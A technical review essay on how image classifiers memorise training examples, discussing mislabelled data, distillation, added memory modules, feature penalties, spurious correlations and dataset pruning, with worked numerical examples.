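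Natural errors also include wrong labels that a classifier predicts without having trained on the image, which random changes almost never produce. Guo reports that a typical ImageNet classifier predicts the dataset's wrong label for 47% of the wrongly labelled validation images. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the relabelling. Others probably repeat errors in the training set. For example, if many sidewinders there are labelled "Saharan horned viper", a network will learn to give sidewinders that label.

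If many similar training images share the same wrong label, each would have a low memorisation score, because the others support that label. The network would also learn the label early, forget it late and predict it consistently during training, so none of these methods would flag the error. Finding such errors requires information from outside the dataset, such as an expert's judgement or the predictions of a model trained on other data.

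Ambiguous images are a separate problem, which Li and colleagues exclude from the scope of their method. The willow tree picture is neither mislabelled nor necessarily rare, but a detector may flag it because the network scores "forest" higher. Such ambiguity is common, since a third of ImageNet's validation images have more than one valid label. Deleting these images or replacing their labels would discard correct information. Volkov and colleagues instead record all the labels that apply.

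## Whether memorising these images helps on new images

According to the long-tail theory, a network loses accuracy on new images if it fails to fit its rare training images. Consistent with this, removing the memorised images from ImageNet lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random ones did. Yet some training methods both lower memorisation and raise test accuracy.

Part of this conflict is arithmetic, because in a network that fits every training label, better accuracy on new images automatically lowers the average memorisation score. The theory predicts only that accuracy on new images suffers when the network still gets training images wrong after training. A lower score therefore challenges the theory only if in-sample accuracy has fallen and test accuracy has still risen, as sometimes happens with distillation.

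### Distillation

In distillation, a small student network learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher network predicts, instead of from the dataset's labels. The probabilities come from the teacher's raw outputs z and a temperature T:

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher outputs 6 for "willow tree", 3 for "forest" and 0 for "sunflower" on a picture. With T = 1, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and nearly 0. With T = 3, which Lukasik and colleagues used for the CIFAR datasets, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student no longer has to give "willow tree" a probability near 1, so it has less need to memorise that label.

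Lukasik and colleagues trained each teacher on the same 70% subset as its student when estimating the students' memorisation scores. This matters because a teacher's probabilities for one example can reveal what it has memorised about others. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that students learned some of a teacher's memorised labels for examples they had never trained on. In those experiments, the data had no structure to learn, and teacher and student had the same capacity.

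The table shows the CIFAR-100 accuracies of students without distillation and with a ResNet-110 teacher.

| Student | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% → 65% | 57% → 59% | 9 → 6 |
| ResNet-14 | 82% → 68% | 65% → 58% | 17 → 10 |
| ResNet-20 | 90% → 78% | 67% → 64% | 23 → 14 |
| ResNet-32 | 98% → 95% | 69% → 73% | 29 → 22 |
| ResNet-44 | 100% → 98% | 71% → 74% | 29 → 24 |
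| ResNet-56 | 100% → 99% | 71% → 75% | 29 → 24 |

Distillation shrinks the gap, and so the average memorisation score, for every student, but it doesn't always improve test accuracy. The gap shrinks by 7 points for both ResNet-14 and ResNet-32, yet test accuracy falls by 7 points for ResNet-14 and rises by 4 points for ResNet-32. The amount of memorisation that distillation removes therefore doesn't determine its effect on accuracy.

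ResNet-14's loss of accuracy depends on the teacher. With a ResNet-56 teacher, its training accuracy is 81% and its test accuracy rises to 69%. ResNet-110 may be too large a teacher for ResNet-14, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the even smaller ResNet-8 improved slightly when it learned from ResNet-110.

### Does distillation free capacity?

Lukasik and colleagues suggest that distillation means the student need not memorise the hardest images, which frees capacity for easier ones. To check this, they examined the images whose memorisation scores fell when they distilled ResNet-110 into ResNet-32. Of these, 97.2% had increasing memorisation trajectories, compared with 17.5% of all training images.

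The percentage is striking but partly expected, because images with constant trajectories mostly have low scores at every size, and low scores cannot fall much. Many images with increasing trajectories are probably rare and correctly labelled, so the result doesn't show that distillation mainly stops the student from memorising wrong labels.

More importantly, the check covers only training images. It shows where memorisation fell, but not which test images the student got better at or whether capacity contributed to the improvement. Lukasik and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis, and some of their results fit it poorly. ResNet-56 can fit all of CIFAR-100 without a teacher, so it does not obviously lack capacity, but a teacher of the same size still raises its test accuracy from 71% to 75%. It also reaches 75% with ResNet-110 as the teacher, two points above ResNet-110's own accuracy.

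The extra information in the teacher's probabilities could explain these gains instead. A label such as "mostly willow tree, partly forest" gives the student information about both classes, whether or not it is short of capacity. Softening the labels of only the hard images, or of only the easy ones, could test the two explanations. If freed capacity is responsible, softening the hard ones should be enough to produce the gains.

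The result for ResNet-32 is compatible with the long-tail theory in either case. Its training accuracy falls by 3 points, or 1,500 images. If failing to fit each of these lowered test accuracy by as much as it does for a single image in Feldman's Zipf example, the total loss would be about 1.4 points. An improvement on other images could easily outweigh that. The theory compares a network with the best possible one, and ordinary training on CIFAR-100 falls far short of that.

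### Adding memory instead

Some of the same researchers tried the opposite in *ResMem* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), adding an explicit memory to networks too small to fit their training sets. After training, they recorded the network's error on each training image, the given label minus the predicted probabilities. For a new image, they found the training images with the most similar features and added a weighted average of their errors to the prediction.

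Suppose the network scores a new picture of a rose 0.3 for "rose" and 0.6 for "poppy". If it made the same mistake on similar training images, their average error might be +0.4 for "rose" and −0.4 for "poppy". Adding these errors to the scores corrects them to 0.7 and 0.2, so the prediction becomes "rose".

The memory raised ResNet-8's test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.5% to 59.7%. It corrected the predictions for 5.9% of the test images and made correct predictions wrong for 2.7%. Distillation from ResNet-110 raised a ResNet-8's test accuracy to 59%, which is almost the same gain, although the two methods have opposite effects on memorisation. ResNet-8's training accuracy was 65% with distillation and 100% with the memory.

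The gain from the memory shows that fitting the training set more closely can help a network that underfits. It is not clear evidence that memorising single images helps, because each correction averaged over 53 training images.

### Penalising individual features

Becker and colleagues intervene in the features instead of the labels. Their penalty grows with the success of the random-label head:

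penalty = −λ log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the head gives to the image's random label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the formula would reward recovery. The penalty is 2.3λ at p = 0.9 and 0.01λ at p = 0.01.

The penalty's 1.5-point gain with the ViT-B/32 transformer on ImageNet came with lower training accuracy. With ten heads, each predicting its own set of random labels, test accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.2%. When Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels on every pass, which left the head nothing to learn but kept any side effects of the penalty, the gain disappeared. They also froze a network trained with the penalty and trained a new head on its features. The new head recovered about 15% of the random labels, compared with about 70% without the penalty, so the penalty had not merely stopped one particular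 head from predicting them.

When 10% of the ImageNet labels were wrong, the penalised network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but still fitted most of the correct ones, and its test accuracy rose. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing gave similar improvements in this setting, so the benefit may come from reducing overfitting in general rather than from this particular penalty.

The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for both the convolutional WideResNet and a small vision transformer, which suggests that the difference from ImageNet is due to the dataset rather than the architecture.

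In both CIFAR-100 experiments, training accuracy hardly changed, so the fall in test accuracy widened the gap between the two, and the average memorisation score must have gone up. The penalty reduced the information in the features about individual images, but the networks still fitted those images' labels and depended more on having trained on them. The fall in test accuracy is evidence that distinctive features can be useful, but it doesn't show what happens when a network stops memorising labels in Feldman's sense.

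### Are sparse data the reason?

Becker and colleagues attribute the contrast to how densely a dataset covers each class. When a class has many images, the features they share are likely to be real properties of the class, and a network that can't single out individual images has to learn them. When a class has few images, the shared features may be coincidences in the sample, so a new image may resemble one training image more than the supposed common pattern.

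To test this, they trained ViT-B/32 on different fractions of ImageNet. The penalty improved test accuracy only when the network trained on a large part of the dataset. If memorisation were always harmful, the penalty should have helped most on the smaller subsets, where the random-label head recovered more labels. On ImageNet-LT, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Larger classes sometimes improved, but not always.

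The evidence supports the explanation, but no fixed number of images per class separates the two outcomes. Accuracy still falls on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images in every class, far more than 80. The penalty on ImageNet-LT was also ten times the best setting for the full dataset, which may exaggerate the damage to small classes.

Shrinking a dataset also makes it easier to fit. ViT-B/32 does not completely fit the full ImageNet, so a penalty can change which images it fits. On a small subset it may fit every image despite the penalty, as the networks trained on CIFAR-100 did. The experiment therefore changes both the density of the data and the network's spare capacity. Training networks of several sizes on the same subset would help separate the two effects.

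Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's capacity affects how much memorisation helps. The memory they added to ResNet-8 helped more as they increased the training set from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-100. If memorisation were useful only when data are sparse, the gain should have shrunk. It grew because ResNet-8 could fit a smaller share of a larger training set, which left more errors for the memory to correct.

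### Exceptions to a shortcut

Memorisation can also do harm when every label is correct. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies datasets with a spurious correlation, where a feature usually accompanies a label in training but may not elsewhere. In the paper's example, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

In an example with 1,000 training pictures, 900 have the usual background and 100 have the other one. The animal feature is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background feature is +5 for grass and −5 for sand, which is larger because the background is easier to pick up. A linear classifier that starts from zero first moves each weight in proportion to the average product of the feature and the label. This average is 1 for the animal and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the background. A cow on grass then scores 1 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 21, which is correct.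 A cow on sand scores 1 × 1 − 4 × 5 = −19, so the classifier calls it a camel.

If the pictures contain nothing else, the classifier can fix the 100 exceptions only by giving more weight to the animal, and it will then also recognise new cows on sand. But real pictures contain accidental details, such as a particular rock. The classifier can link each exception's label to the details in that picture, with almost no effect on how it classifies other pictures. Training accuracy then reaches 100%, leaving no errors that would make the classifier give more weight to the animal. A new picture of a cow on sand doesn't contain the same details, so the classifier still labels it a camel.

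The resulting classifier is 90% accurate on new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds and 50% accurate if each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds. The exceptions have memorisation scores near 1 and the other pictures have scores near 0. Bayat and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. With very large datasets and enough accidental detail, predictions for new images almost always follow the background, even if the background matches the label only slightly more than half the time in training. Without the accidental detail, the classifier learns the animal and classifies new images correctly.

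A cow on sand looks like one of the rare images that a network should memorise under the long-tail theory. The two accounts differ on coupling, Feldman's assumption that a network's prediction for a training image carries over to similar images. In the cow example the accidental details are random, so memorising one cow on sand doesn't help the network classify another. It would help if the network had memorised something that cows on sand share.

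Experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, suggest that deep networks behave somewhat like the linear classifier. Bayat and colleagues found higher estimated self-influence for birds on mismatched backgrounds. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed disturbance to the images after training. Predictions flipped far more often for the mismatched birds, as expected if the network had fitted them one by one. Rebalancing the training set with the images found this way raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%.

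The background also distorts difficulty scores. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* shows that removing the backgrounds from Waterbirds images changes their EL2N scores considerably. A common bird can therefore score as harder than an unusual one merely because of its background.

Bayat and colleagues' remedy takes held-out probabilities for each image, predicted by networks that did not train on it, and adds their logarithms to the outputs of the network being trained. Suppose the held-out probability of "cow" is 0.95 for a cow on grass and 0.05 for a cow on sand. Before the network has learned anything, its loss is about 0.05 on the cow on grass and 3.0 on the cow on sand. Learning the background again would reduce the loss little, so training mostly pushes the network to recognise the animal.

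On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.6% to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5% and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. The networks on Waterbirds also had lower self-influence, especially for the exceptions. When the researchers had no group labels for choosing the final model, standard training did worse on Waterbirds, and the remedy improved average accuracy too. Whether less memorisation helps can depend on which new images one counts, because a background clue is useful only while the mix of backgrounds stays the same and becomes harmful when it changes.

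### Infrared images of tissue

Overfitting can also come from patterns that many training images share. *Anatomy of a failure* compares colour photographs of stained prostate tissue from 14 patients with infrared images of the same tissue, which have ten channels of chemical information. In a tumour recognition test on patients outside the training set, ResNet-50 classified 83.9% of the stained images correctly, but only 76.4% of the infrared ones.

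The infrared images contained the necessary information, since a network trained on artificial stained images generated from them reached 83.2%. But the infrared network relied almost entirely on average chemical signals. When the researchers blurred away all spatial detail and retrained the networks, the infrared network lost less than half a point, while the network for stained images lost more than 20.

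The researchers then removed the hardest 5% of the training images and retrained the networks. They estimated that the networks for stained images had memorised 4.9 percentage points more of these images than the infrared networks had. After retraining, test accuracy stayed about the same for the stained-image networks and rose by 2.36 points for the infrared networks. The paper concludes that the infrared networks had overfitted by learning misleading patterns spread over many images, which do more damage than memorised exceptions.

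This is consistent with the link between memorisation and the accuracy gap, even though the infrared networks had the wider gap, at 11.2 points against 6.2. The link holds only if the test images come from the same source as the training images, and here they came from different patients. If many images from one patient share a misleading pattern, the network can still learn it when one of those images is left out. The pattern then widens the gap without raising any image's memorisation score.

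The gain of 2.36 points is uncertain because the 95% interval for infrared accuracy is 5 points either way, although comparing accuracy on the same 15 splits of the patients is more precise than this suggests. Giving more weight to images that a first network had misclassified, which is nearly the opposite of removing hard images, raised infrared accuracy by 4.0 points. There are too few patients to tell whether the hardest images were harmful.

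### Removing, softening and penalising

The interventions change different things, even on the same images. Removing the cockpit photograph from the training set takes away everything the network could learn from it. Distillation keeps the photograph but replaces its label with the teacher's probabilities, which may still favour "airplane" because the teacher has memorised it. The random-label penalty keeps the photograph and its label but discourages the network from giving it distinctive features. Removal can therefore lower accuracy even if distillation raises it.

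The effect of removal also depends on which images are memorised. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) tests a pruning method on a dataset with many wrong labels. Nearly all of the first 10% of images it removed were mislabelled, and removing up to 70% still gave higher accuracy than training on the full dataset. By contrast, *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) studies networks that learn features without labels, and so cannot memorise wrong ones. Removing the images these networks had memorised most, by a related measure, lowered accuracy on later classification tasks more than removing random images did.

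Pruning research need not contradict the sparse-data explanation, because pruning changes which images a network trains on, whereas the penalty changes how it fits them. *Data Pruning* (2026) discusses earlier advice to remove easy images when data are plentiful and hard ones when data are scarce, while Becker and colleagues find memorisation most useful when data are scarce. If only a few images can be kept, typical ones are more useful because they represent larger subpopulations, but a rare image may still be worth fitting once it is in the training set. In the most extreme tests in *Data Pruning*, random selection beat every difficulty score, which suggests that a very small training set needs both easy and hard images.

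In theory, keeping only hard images can help when data is plentiful. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, for a simple classifier with N input features and P training examples, where P is far larger than N, the best strategy is to train on roughly the 2N hardest examples. The error then falls in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P. The proof assumes that the labels follow the same rule as in the test set and that the ranking by difficulty is perfect. Neither assumption holds for the memorised images in ImageNet, many of which have wrong labels.

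A fairer comparison would apply all three interventions to one network and dataset, and report accuracy separately for the test images that depend on a memorised training image. Feldman and Zhang found 888 such test images in CIFAR-100. If distillation raises overall accuracy but lowers it on those 888, memorisation was helping with them and the gain came from other test images. If accuracy rises on both, the distilled network can recognise the 888 images without memorising the training images closest to them.
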